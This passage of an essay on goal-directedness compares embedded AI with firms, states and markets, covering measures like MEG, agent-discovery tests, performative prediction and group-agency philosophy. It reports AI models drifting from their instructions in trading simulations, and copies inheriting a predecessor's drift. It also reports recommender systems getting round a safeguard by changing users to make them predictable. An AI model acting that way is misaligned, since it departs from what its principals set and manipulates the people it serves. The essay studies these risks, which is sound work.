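MEG = max over m of E[ ln m(d | s) − ln(1/n) ]

In the formula, s is what the mouse sees, d is what it does, m is one of the models from step 2, n is the number of options, and E is the average over the mouse's real behaviour. If there are several decisions, their terms add up.

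For the 80% mouse, the model's average is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing averages ln 0.5, about −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A perfect mouse scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. Scores are measured in nats, units of information based on natural logarithms. But a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that adding a minus sign for worse-than-random performance would fix this.

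In a hypothetical claims office, software chooses between two options in each case, one of which is always cheaper. The candidate goal is saving money.

| How often the software picks the cheaper option | MEG per case, in nats |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 95% | 0.49 |

The first score is tiny, but over 500 such cases it adds up to about 10 nats. The money-saving model therefore gives the office's record a probability more than 20,000 times higher than coin-tossing does. The software favours the cheaper option only slightly, but this is almost certainly not due to chance.

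The software's goal may still have nothing to do with money. Suppose the law favours the cheaper option in 80% of cases and the software always follows the law. It scores 0.19 for saving money but 0.69 for following the law, so anyone who tested only for saving money would have found the wrong goal. If the law favoured the cheaper option in every case, both goals would score 0.69, and no number of past records could distinguish them.

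Researchers can also use MEG to search a class of candidate goals and keep the one that scores best. But any system with fixed habits scores perfectly for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so MacDermott and colleagues say it would not be very insightful to score a language model on the text it produces. They also found that widening the target area in a simulated grid lowered a program's score for reaching it, even though the program played perfectly, because more ways of behaving would have reached it. Closed files are likewise poor evidence of a goal in an office where almost anything the staff do will eventually close a file.

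### Objections to the measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their first example is a mouse in a grid with no cheese. Every strategy there does equally well, so a mouse looking for cheese can't be told apart from one wandering about. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a proposed measure, gives both mice zero. Because zero is also the highest possible score in that grid, Rajcic and Søgaard object that MEG treats all behaviour there as equally goal-directed.

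Zero seems the right score here, because the behaviour gives no evidence about cheese. But in practice, if engineers test a model before giving it any access to an outcome, it will score zero for that outcome whatever it has learned, so a low score at that stage shouldn't reassure anyone.

Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is more serious. A mouse that runs to the cheese may be after that particular piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger, and it may want to eat now or later. Adding a condition to a goal gives a slightly different goal, often with the same behaviour. The claims software might be directed at closing files, closing them cheaply, or closing them before the end of the month. There is probably no general way to choose between such descriptions. But in practice, an official only needs to distinguish those that predict different reactions to a reform.

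The paper then adds a second mouse. If mouse B sees mouse A walk away from the cheese, B's best choice depends on whether A is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best choice depends on how the other chooses, which creates loops that the formula doesn't handle. Game theory can deal with small cases, but the work grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Such loops are common in markets, where some pricing systems learn to punish each other's price cuts, and in a claims office once lawyers work out what its software favours. This limits MEG to parts of an institution where other people's reactions don't matter much.

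Looking inside the system has not clearly avoided these problems. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, but it did no better than chance. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, had more success with a network's activations, the values it computes as it runs. They fine-tuned copies of a language model with either frequent or sparse feedback, and their classifier could tell the copies apart even on a new set of problems. However, they had assumed that sparse feedback goes with goal-directedness, so the classifier may have detected only how each copy was trained.

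Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a model fits a system and doesn't reveal a property of the system itself. Premise 2 can still hold, because a de facto goal is what a system's behaviour returns to, and the premise needs only a description that predicts this. But their conclusion does mean that nobody should speak of an office's one true goal.

### Changing what actions do

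In the claims office where the law and the budget always favour the same decision, the obvious test is to make them conflict and see what the software does. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) builds on this idea by defining an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change the price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to it. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

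Their worked example is another mouse, on ice. It goes the way it chose 75% of the time and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. An experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials, and checks whether its choices change. A further test checks whether the mouse's position is an end or only a means. The experimenter makes position irrelevant to whether the mouse gets cheese. If the mouse then stops adjusting to how slippery the ice is, position was only a means.

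Managers in the benefits office could run the same test by no longer counting abandoned appeals as closed and letting the model refit to the new figures. If the long waits for people with several past employers then ended, the system had been directed at closing files, and discouraging people was a means of doing that. If the waits continued, the managers would need another explanation.

The answer also depends on how much of the system one includes. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone fails the test. But its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat and its designers together pass. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most programs trained by reward. The finished program no longer learns, so it generally fails, while the training process passes. In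 the office, then, the goal belongs to the whole cycle of ranking, record-keeping, refitting and renewal. That cycle includes people who chose a target for closed files, but nobody chose the queue that resulted.

Kenton and colleagues give an example of how an unwanted goal can get past a safeguard. Recommendation systems may push people towards extreme views because people with extreme views click more predictably. An earlier proposal would reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that it would gain nothing by changing them. They point out that engineers usually build such a model from past clicks. If recommendations change how people click, those changes enter the data and then the reward, and the system adapts to them after all. They reasoned from the design and did not test it on real users, but the designers in the example had specifically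 tried to prevent this outcome.

The test can only find goals among the variables that somebody thought to include. If the real target is missing, the test will label one of the target's causes as the goal. The proof that the method works also assumes that agents always respond optimally. Running the test requires someone to change something in the world and wait for the system to adapt, which is easy with a counting rule but nearly impossible with a labour market.

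### Measurements on language models

Most experiments on language models have measured how well they pursue goals that people gave them. To separate effort from ability, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested each model on the parts of a task. They then estimated how well it would do on the whole task if it used those abilities fully, and compared the estimate with its actual performance. A score of 1 means the model fully used its abilities, and 0 means it did no better than random.

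In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks after measuring their heights with an unreliable ruler. Models took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. Most of the models tested, all from spring 2025 or earlier, fell short of full goal-directedness, though later models may well do better. Everitt and colleagues point out that they measured only how well the models pursued the goal in the prompt. Training may have given the models other aims, such as finishing quickly, and what looks like a lack of effort could be the pursuit of one of those.

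Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a more direct hint of an unrequested goal in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B find its way across small grids. In some grids it needed a key to open a door, and it managed this every time. Then they removed the door and left the key, now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, though nobody had told it to collect keys, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. They suspect that it had absorbed the link between keys and progress from text about games. The pull was weak, since about 97% of the model's moves were still optimal. To show a de facto goal, someone would have to block the way to the key and see whether the model went round the obstacle.

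Arghal and colleagues also trained small programs to read the model's internal map of the grid. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. Many apparent failures to pursue the goal were therefore probably mistakes about where things were. However, the researchers could not reliably change the model's behaviour by editing single layers of its internal states, so it is still unclear whether the model uses this map to choose its moves.

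Other researchers have studied how AI models drift from goals they were given. In a *Technical Report* (2025), Arike and colleagues introduced a simulated stock-trading job to test this, and found that every model drifted further from its instructions over long runs and under pressure to do something else. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the test with newer models, telling them to maximise profit while messages urged them to cut emissions instead. All but the older GPT-4o-mini followed their instructions almost perfectly for 30 rounds.

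The newer models then took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Several that had been steady on their own now continued in the wrong direction, and across the trading experiments only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drifting. In a related test where the goal changed partway through, most models recognised the right goal and put new money into the right shares, but failed to sell the wrong ones they had inherited. The size of the effect depended heavily on the setting, and a second simulation, of a hospital emergency room, gave only preliminary support.

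These were short simulations with models from 2025, so we can't learn much from them about how often drift happens in real offices. But they suggest how an unchosen goal could outlast the system that started it. When an office replaces its software, it usually gives the new system the old one's records, and the new system could pick up the goal from them.

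## Firms, states and markets as goal-directed systems

Organisations were passing on their goals long before they had software. Nokia began in 1865 as a pulp mill in Finland. It later sold rubber boots, cables and mobile phones, and after it stopped making phones in 2014 it continued to make equipment for telephone networks. Nokia fits Stross's joke about companies as slow AIs because it found new revenue more than once after an old source declined. Nobody who worked at the original mill lived to see the phones. Kodak adapted much less well, and filed for bankruptcy in 2012 after digital cameras had replaced film. States can be persistent too. Eight American presidents in a row, from Truman to Reagan, tried to contain the Soviet Union, using alliances, loans, spies and wars.

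Firms and states, and perhaps markets, seem to pursue goals without experience, and premise 3 treats them as a precedent. A critic could reply that only the people inside an organisation have goals, or that the organisation has experience as well as goals.

### List's argument for group agents

List argues that a firm or a state can be a group agent, an organised collective that meets the same three conditions for intentional agency as a person does.

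1. We can't make sense of what some organised collectives do unless we treat them as intentional agents.
2. If we can't explain something's behaviour without supposing that it has a certain property, we have a provisional reason to believe that it really has that property.

List supports the first step with examples from the social sciences. Economists often model a firm as a single rational actor that maximises profit, and many scholars of international relations treated the United States and the Soviet Union as two players in a game. List adds that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economist's picture of a selfish, rational actor better than any human does. The second step comes from a general attitude to science. Physicists can't explain falling stones or radio without gravity and electromagnetic fields, so it is reasonable to believe in both until a better theory does without them.

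The argument covers only some groups. The pedestrians on a street aren't a group agent, and neither are workers on strike, because each striker's own reasons explain what happens. The members of a group agent can disagree bitterly about its direction, as long as treating it as one agent still explains what it does overall. Moen (2019) notes in *Redundant Group Agency* that, on the theory List developed with the philosopher Philip Pettit, a group under a dictator is not an agent in its own right, because the dictator's attitudes account for everything the group does. A company whose founder controls every vote may therefore not be a group agent.

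The first step is weaker than List's examples suggest, because economists don't always treat the firm as an actor. In 1976 Michael Jensen and William Meckling argued that a firm is not an individual but a set of contracts among people who want different things. Their approach can explain why managers spend shareholders' money on comfortable offices, which the single-actor model can't. The single-actor model still predicts well how a firm will respond to a new tax or a cheaper rival. So whether we need to treat a firm as an agent depends on what we want to explain, and "indispensable" is probably too strong.

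The second step also has a problem, because a useful model can include something that isn't there. Engineers could hardly design pipes without treating water as a continuous fluid, but they know that it consists of molecules. Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, asks whether group agency is a fiction of this sort. Pettit, in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, defends realism against three versions of the charge: that talk of group agents is metaphor, that the agency really belongs to particular individuals, and that social theory can do without group agents.

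Premise 3 does not require settling this dispute. If treating Nokia as an agent correctly predicts that it will look for another business when phones become unprofitable, then Nokia has a de facto goal, even if philosophers later decide that "Nokia wants revenue" is a convenient fiction.

### How a board can overrule its members

List and Pettit also have an argument based on how a group's members make decisions. Suppose the agency in charge of the imagined benefits office has a three-member board that must decide whether to buy a new claims system. All three members agree that the agency should buy the system if and only if it is accurate enough and saves money.

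| | Is it accurate enough? | Does it save money? | Should the agency buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each member's views are consistent, the majority's views are not. By two votes to one, the board holds that the system is accurate, that it saves money, and that the agency should not buy it. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. If the board votes only on the purchase, it rejects the system. If it votes on accuracy and savings and lets those results decide, it buys a system that two of its three members oppose.

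A firm can even act in a way that all its members reject. Futility Closet's *The Discursive Dilemma* (2016) retells an example of Pettit's in which three employees consider giving up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the measure works and the sacrifice is bearable. If each employee doubts a different condition, two of the three accept each condition, but nobody supports the measure. A firm that decided by voting on the conditions would still adopt it.

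A board could avoid this by voting only on final decisions, but it couldn't give coherent reasons for them. An auditor who asked why the agency turned down the new system would find that most of the board thought it accurate and most thought it cheap. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argues that any group with declared purposes will face this dilemma and must resolve it by making the group as a whole consistent, even if that means overriding its members' views. The group can do this by voting on the conditions and letting those results settle the decision. Pettit has also defended a looser method, in which members discuss the inconsistent result and change their votes until the group's position is consistent.

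The dilemma shows that a group's judgement can differ from what most or even all of its members think. It doesn't show that the group contains anything beyond its members and their procedure, and List and Pettit don't believe the group contains anything more. Anyone who knew the voting rule and the six votes on the conditions could predict what the board will do without mentioning the board's beliefs.

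Moen's main objection is that members will vote against their own beliefs to get the outcome they want. Member B thinks the system is accurate but doesn't want to buy it. If the board votes on the conditions first, an honest vote on accuracy makes the purchase more likely, so B votes that the system is inaccurate. The board then rejects the system, and its minutes record a belief about accuracy that two of its three members don't hold. In Moen's own example, everyone in a political party knows that greenhouse gases warm the planet, but a majority votes to deny it so that the party won't have to support cutting emissions. An observer who expects the party to believe what the evidence supports will be wrong, and can see why by looking at the individual members.

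List and Pettit recognise the problem and suggest that a group could encourage honest voting by getting its members to care more about the reasons and less about the result. Moen considers this too idealised for real groups, which seems right. But strategic voting does more to undermine the claim that groups form true beliefs than the claim that they have goals. Someone who assumed that the party wanted to avoid climate policy, and would deny whatever stood in the way, would have predicted its vote very well. Moen accepts that individuals also deny facts to protect their comforts, but replies that a person, unlike a party, has no smaller agents scheming inside. The false belief does arise differently in the two cases, but an outsider would make the same prediction in both.

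Peter French's *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979) instead locates corporate agency in the internal decision structure that every corporation has. One part of this structure is the organisation chart, which sets out who reports to whom and who may decide what. The other is a set of rules for recognising a decision as the corporation's own, because it went through the right offices and fits established policy. French imagines three executives voting on whether Gulf Oil should join a uranium cartel. Each may have private reasons for voting to join, but on French's account, if the vote follows the rules and serves company policy, Gulf Oil has joined for reasons of its own. Similarly, a draft becomes the agency's ruling when a referee signs it.

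The philosopher John Danley objected that such structures don't reflect how people in companies really make decisions. His objection has some force, and it suggests judging a firm's goals by what it keeps doing, with its organisation chart as a rough guide to how it does it. French's account could also apply to embedded AI. He was thinking of people, but a rule about whose output counts as the firm's decision could name a program as easily as a manager.

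### Whether a firm or a state feels anything

The philosophers Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz found that the people they surveyed were far more willing to say that a group intends something than that it feels something. A later study by Bryce Huebner and colleagues found that this intuition depends partly on culture, so it can't settle the question.

*What is it like to be a group agent?* (List 2015, published in *Noûs* in 2018) begins by separating experience from awareness. The FBI can be aware of a piece of evidence, in the sense that it holds the information and can use and report it. A university closed for the holidays is in a sense asleep, and a newspaper scandal will wake it. Neither example implies that the institution has experiences.

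To decide whether it does, List turns to integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed. According to this theory, a system is more conscious the more its parts depend on one another. The measure of this dependence is Φ (phi). List uses a simplified version:

Φ = EI(A→B) + EI(B→A)

A and B are two halves of the system, split so that they depend on each other as little as possible, allowing for their size. EI(B→A) is how uncertain A's next state is, in bits, if we know A's present state but set B's at random. For example, two clerks, A and B, might each hold a card that reads 0 or 1. If each clerk switches their own card to the other number every minute, we can always predict A's next card from the present one, so Φ is 0. If each clerk copies the other's card instead, A's next card has 1 bit of uncertainty. The same is true of B's, so Φ is 2.

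List gives three reasons to expect a low Φ in real organisations. First, organisations divide into departments that work largely by themselves. Second, even a central body such as a board would keep much of its function if some members started behaving at random, because the others would adjust. Third, most of an organisation's information processing happens in individual heads, with comparatively little between them. List estimates that a typical group agent's Φ would be far below a mouse's.

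Tononi's theory also includes an "exclusion postulate", according to which consciousness exists only at the level where integration is highest. In a firm that level is presumably the individual employee, so the firm itself would have no experience.

This argument depends on a controversial theory. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described a system that only does mechanical calculations yet has an enormous Φ. List can accept this example because the argument requires high Φ to be necessary for rich consciousness, not sufficient. But if Φ has nothing to do with consciousness, the argument fails. *What it might be like to be a group agent* objects more narrowly that groups could in principle integrate enough information to be conscious, though their experience would probably differ greatly from their members'.

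In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, Schwitzgebel (2014) argues for the opposite view, starting from materialism, which holds that people are conscious because of how the matter in them is organised. Most materialists think that rabbits are conscious, and would say the same of intelligent aliens with very different bodies. Schwitzgebel invents two such species. One is a squid-like creature whose thinking is spread across a thousand detachable limbs, which communicate by light. The other looks like a woolly mammoth and has ten million insects in place of a brain, but it makes friends, holds political office and enjoys Shakespeare. If both are conscious, then a creature can be conscious even when its parts are physically separate or have their own minds.

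Schwitzgebel then applies the same standards to the United States, counting its people as parts of it. A human brain has roughly 10¹⁴ connections between neurons. The country has about 300 million people, each with about 100 million light-sensitive cells in an eye. Even if only one three-hundredth of what those cells pick up counts as information from other people, that still gives about 10¹⁴ connections between people. The country also responds to its surroundings, as when its army goes round a mountain, and monitors itself, as when its Census Bureau counts its people. Schwitzgebel argues that it meets the usual materialist criteria at least as well as a rabbit does.

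David Chalmers suggested, without endorsing it, a reply similar to List's third reason: the country's cleverness comes mostly from clever individuals and only slightly from the relations between them. Schwitzgebel answers that a rabbit may spot a snake in much the same way, with a specialised visual system doing most of the processing and passing on the result. He also attacks the exclusion postulate, which implies that every voter would lose consciousness if a large enough election integrated more information than a human brain, and that a single extra postal ballot could be enough to cause this.

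François Kammerer, in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015), proposed another principle for denying that groups are conscious. Schwitzgebel, in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, replied that the principle looks ad hoc and makes a group's consciousness depend oddly on details inside its members. Schwitzgebel isn't certain that the United States is conscious, and allows that his argument may only challenge materialists to find better criteria.

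If Schwitzgebel's conclusion is true, large states are not examples of agency without experience, and premise 3 loses some of its best cases. But List and Schwitzgebel both describe states as goal-directed based on what states do. Historians explain American policy towards the Soviet Union without referring to what it felt like to be the United States. So even if a state has experiences, the explanations that led people to attribute goals to it don't depend on them.

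### Markets and the sum they seem to maximise

A market has no board and no organisation chart, yet under certain conditions it ends up where a planner might have put it. In 1960 the economist Takashi Negishi studied competitive equilibrium, the situation in which prices have settled so that people want to buy exactly as much as others want to sell. Negishi showed that such an equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of people's welfare:

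W = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

Here u₁ is the first person's welfare, meaning how well they can satisfy their preferences, and α₁ is its weight. Each person's weight is 1 divided by the welfare they would gain from one more pound. An extra pound usually adds less to a rich person's welfare, so the rich usually have larger weights.

Suppose Ann and Bo live on an island with 12 loaves of bread and 12 bundles of firewood. Ann owns all the bread and 6 bundles, and Bo owns the other 6 bundles. Each person's welfare is ln(loaves) + ln(bundles), so more of either good always helps, but each extra unit helps less than the one before. The equilibrium price is one loaf for one bundle. Ann swaps 3 loaves for 3 bundles and ends up with 9 of each, leaving Bo with 3 of each.

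At those prices Ann's property was worth 18 loaves and Bo's was worth 6, a ratio of three to one. A planner who counted Ann's welfare three times as heavily as Bo's would have chosen the same division, while one who counted them equally would have given each 6 loaves and 6 bundles. The weights are exactly proportional to wealth in this example, but in general they only tend to rise with it.

The market can maximise the sum without having the unattractive goal of doing so. Ann and Bo know only the price and their own wishes, and neither is trying to maximise the sum. No other part of the market represents it either. Similarly, few people would say that a soap film on a wire loop is trying to minimise its area, although it takes the shape with the smallest area.

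We also infer the weights from the outcome, so finding them is no evidence of an aim. As long as people's welfare rises ever more slowly with consumption, every efficient division (one where nobody could gain without somebody else losing) maximises some weighted sum of their welfare. We could therefore find a "goal" of this kind in any efficient arrangement. MacDermott and colleagues' measure has the same weakness when applied to fixed habits.

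The island's market also fails a simple test of persistence. Suppose someone takes 6 of Ann's loaves and gives them to Bo before trading starts. Both now own 6 loaves and 6 bundles, and neither has any reason to trade. The market stays at this new division, with equal weights, rather than returning to 9 and 3, so anyone who thought its goal was to favour Ann three to one would have predicted the wrong outcome.

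Markets return to some outcomes after a disturbance. After a bad wheat harvest, the price of wheat goes up, bakers use more rye, traders import grain, and farmers sow more wheat for the next year. Supply and demand come back into balance, and if a government blocks the imports, the other responses get stronger. This looks like persistence and plasticity, so balancing supply and demand could count as a de facto goal of the market. But people with goals of their own make every correction, and we can explain the whole process by describing those people.

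List's argument gives little support for treating markets as agents, because economists usually treat the buyers and sellers as the agents. Jensen and Meckling remarked that people seldom make the mistake of thinking of the wheat market as an individual. *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent* argues that, in practice, only a group's dealings with others can establish that it is an agent, and that the group agents we recognise can all make contracts and commitments. Unlike a firm, the wheat market can't promise to deliver wheat in March. Premise 3 should therefore rely on firms and states, and treat markets as systems that can keep producing an outcome without being agents.

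### Artificial agents or social technologies

The political theorist David Runciman makes the fullest case for the precedent in *The Handover* (2023). He argues that modern states, built since the seventeenth century, and modern corporations, built since the eighteenth and nineteenth, are superhuman machines. In his view, they are comparable to AI because they can act in the world, whether or not they can be said to think. People built them for safety and convenience, came to depend on them, and can't be sure of controlling them.

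Many powerful organisations are much older, including the Catholic Church and the Roman Empire, but Runciman doesn't count ancient Rome as a robot because people can't copy it as they can modern states and corporations. The same basic modern design works in very different places and with very different people, which Runciman thinks is part of why Denmark and South Korea are both rich. He calls the resulting growth in wealth and lifespan the "First Singularity", after futurists' name for the transformation they expect from AI. Building AI also took the money and power of states and corporations.

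In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, political scientist Henry Farrell and statistician Cosma Shalizi compare AI to markets and bureaucracies, but deny that any of the three has anything that could reasonably be called intentions. They call all three social technologies, meaning systematic ways of rearranging relationships among people. All three work by simplifying. A price, a census category and a language model each summarise more detail than anyone could handle directly, and each loses information in the process.

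Farrell and Shalizi give the example of the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago. Merchants sorted wheat into a few broad grades so that buyers could trade it without inspecting it. The owners of grain elevators then learned to mix good wheat with worse until the blend only just qualified for the higher grade, profiting at the farmers' expense. Farmers were angry but found it hard to organise against a system that looked purely technical. In Farrell and Shalizi's view, the useful questions are what a simplification leaves out and who benefits from it, not what goals the grading system has.

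This disagreement is partly about words. Farrell and Shalizi accept that bureaucracies represent the world and act on it, which is a good part of what List requires. They dispute that anything in a bureaucracy amounts to an intention, and their best evidence comes from Herbert Simon, who studied both organisations and AI. Simon held that people can't find the best solution to most problems because the world is too complicated for their minds. They "satisfice", or settle for a solution that is good enough, and build organisations that help them do it. Simon also found that an organisation's aims often conflict. The Work Projects Administration, an American jobs agency of the 1930s and 40s, had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving the unemployed immediate help. Officials at every level kept adjusting such compromises, so the day's work could seldom be traced all the way back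 to a final goal.

A system can have a goal and still settle for good enough. A thermostat stops heating at twenty degrees, and a firm that relaxes once it earns 8% a year may look for customers when it earns 5%. Simon's work counts against picturing institutions as relentless maximisers, and it also suggests that ordinary institutions contain slack, such as the hour a referee can spend on a difficult file because nobody needs the office to work faster.

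Conflicting aims are a bigger problem for premise 3. If an agency pursues one aim this year and another the next, treating it as a single agent won't help much in predicting what it does. The premise therefore fits a benefits office with several legal duties less well than a firm that must make a profit to survive. The fit may improve once managers start judging the office by a single weekly figure.

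### People who refuse, leak or leave

The comparison between institutions and AI is weakest where it concerns the people inside institutions, who can refuse orders, protest or leak secrets. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered the attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. Richardson and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, both resigned instead, but the next official in line carried out the order. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a protest against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen left. Google let the contract lapse. The public learned about the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on it, gave copies to newspapers.

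Such people are part of how group agents work. Pettit (2023) includes "individual acquiescence" among the five elements of group agency, so a group can act only while enough of its members go along with it. Runciman likewise accepts that states and corporations have not entirely escaped their human make-up, and suggests that thinking machines may change this.

Human discretion isn't always a safeguard. Farrell and Shalizi describe how provincial officials in Maoist China exaggerated their harvests, and how the central authorities took crops based on those figures, leaving more than 30 million people to starve. Lower officials in China still bend policies to their own advantage. Frustration with such behaviour is one reason leaders like the idea of AI agents that simply obey. Dean Ball, later the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, predicted in 2025 that a chief executive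 would be able to give an order that up to millions of agents would readily obey.

Farrell and Shalizi doubt that it will be so simple, partly because officials will learn to doctor the documents that the AI reads. Developers also train many models to refuse some requests. But a thousand human referees will differ enough that a few will probably balk at a cruel order, while copies of one model will probably all respond to it in much the same way.

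A firm may feel nothing, but everyone who works in it is conscious, and these people supply its intelligence and much of its restraint. Firms and states are therefore evidence that a system can pursue goals without having experience itself, but not that it could do so if none of its parts had experience either. Evidence for that has to come from AI.

| | Firm | State | Market | Embedded AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
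| Representation | Accounts, forecasts, staff knowledge | Statistics, files, intelligence reports | Prices, spread among traders | Data and the model's internal states |
| Goal | Usually profit, recorded in plans and budgets | Several, often in conflict | None that any part represents | A proxy objective that people set, and perhaps a learned goal |
| Action | Contracts, products, hiring | Laws, taxes, force | Only the separate trades of its members | Scores, drafts and decisions that staff or software carry out |
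| Persistence and plasticity | Often strong, though many firms fail | Strong for some aims, across changes of government | Strong for balancing supply and demand, none for a fixed division of welfare | Little in a frozen model, more where people keep refitting and renewing it |
| Dependence on people | High: staff can refuse, leak or leave | High: officials, soldiers and voters can refuse | High, though one person's exit rarely matters | People build, buy and maintain it, but fewer of them handle each decision |

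## How optimisation, access and time let a system steer an institution

Embedded AI acts through the institution around it, so premise 4 needs an explanation of how a program that ranks files or drafts letters could end up steering the people who bought it. That explanation combines optimisation pressure, access and time, each of which has little effect alone.

Optimisation pressure, the push towards better scores, has no effect on an institution that ignores the results. Suppose engineers refit a fraud model every night, but nobody reads its forecasts. The model may become very accurate without changing what the agency does. A paper form from 1985 has plenty of access, because every claimant has to fill it in, and a badly worded question can cost people money for decades. But the form does the same harm every year, since nobody rewrites it in response to results. More time would not change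 either case, because the forecasts would still be unread and the question would still be badly worded.

A system with optimisation, access and time changes the world through its outputs, and engineers repeatedly refit it to data that reflects those changes.

### Predictions that change what they predict

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed a mathematical theory of this loop. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the predicted outcome. In their example, a bank predicts that a loan applicant may well default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also undermine itself, for example when an app recommends a clear road and so many drivers take it that it jams.

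Suppose that an agency sends inspectors wherever a model predicts fraud. In one district they would find 10 cases a month without any model, and each case that the model predicts brings enough extra inspection to find another half a case:

fraud found = 10 + 0.5 × prediction

Engineers first fit the model to old records, so it predicts 10 fraud cases. The inspectors then find 15, and the engineers refit the model to 15. The next two rounds take the prediction to 17.5 and 18.75, and later rounds bring it closer to 20. When the model predicts 20, the inspectors find 20. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, which means that refitting it to the data it helped to produce gives the same model. Anyone who compared its forecasts with the results would judge it perfectly accurate, although the district may have no more fraud than when the model predicted 10.

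In this example, the 0.5 represents access, the refitting is optimisation pressure, and the rounds are time. The model stays at 10 if it has no access. It also stays at 10 if it is never refitted, although the inspectors then find 15 cases every month. With a single round, it only reaches 15. The table shows how much the result depends on access.

| Extra cases found per case predicted | First fit | One refit | Two refits | Three refits | Settles at |
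|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 18 | 24.4 | 29.5 | 50 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | Never |

At 1 or above, the figure grows without limit. In a real district it would stop growing when the agency ran out of inspectors or fraud to find, but by then most of the inspectors might be in one place.

Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this threshold. Retraining settles on a single stable model if

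ε × β / γ < 1

where ε is how far the data shift when the model changes by one unit, β is how sharply the slope of the training error responds to such changes, and γ is the least curvature that the error has. For squared error, the usual measure in forecasting, β and γ are equal, so the condition is simply that ε is below 1. In the inspectors' district ε is 0.5. If any of the theorem's assumptions fails, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least a half and 1 whenever it predicts less, so each refit flips the prediction from 1 to 0 and back for ever.

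The fraud model passes half of the test for a de facto goal. Suppose flu keeps the inspectors at home for a month and the next refit lowers the prediction to 12. Once they are back, the prediction rises to 16, 18 and 19 and returns to 20, so the loop has persistence. Suppose instead that a manager reassigns the inspectors to other work and the forecasts no longer affect where anyone goes. The prediction falls because few cases still come in, and nothing in the loop brings the inspectors back or finds fraud in another way. The loop therefore has no plasticity, and "drift" describes its behaviour better than "pursuit".

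Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic about such loops, because retraining settles on a scaled-up version of something real. The district's stable figure of 20 is double its original 10. If every district has the same feedback strength, all their figures double and the ranking of districts stays correct. Hardt gives the example of a platform where 90% of a click comes from how prominently the site displays an item and only 10% from the item's quality. With a suitable adjustment at each refit, repeated training still ends up ranking items by quality. On this view, the loop distorts the numbers but doesn't change the institution's direction.

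That depends on the feedback being about equally strong everywhere, and Hardt's formulas for uneven feedback show what happens otherwise. Suppose one district would yield 12 cases without the model and has a feedback strength of 0.5, so it settles at 24. Another would yield only 10, but its fraud is easy to spot once someone is looking, perhaps because it happens at market stalls rather than in accountants' offices, so its feedback strength is 0.8 and it settles at 50. Without anyone choosing this, the agency ends up sending most of its inspectors to the district with less fraud.

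### Systems that gain by changing people

The fraud model gets no reward for finding more fraud, and it drifts upwards only because engineers keep making it accurate. Other systems score better on their objective if they change the people they deal with. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a recommender whose designers measure how well it predicts clicks. Its score can improve if it learns more about its users, or if the users become easier to predict, for instance because those with unusual tastes leave.

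Krueger and colleagues tested which kinds of training lead a system to exploit the second route. In one test, a program had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero, so the best guess was zero for both. But if it guessed more than a half for one number, the other became easier to predict in the next round. In another test, a program played a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered its score by half a point in the current round and raised it by a whole point in the next. The designers set the program to maximise only its score in the current round, so if it worked as intended, it would never cooperate.

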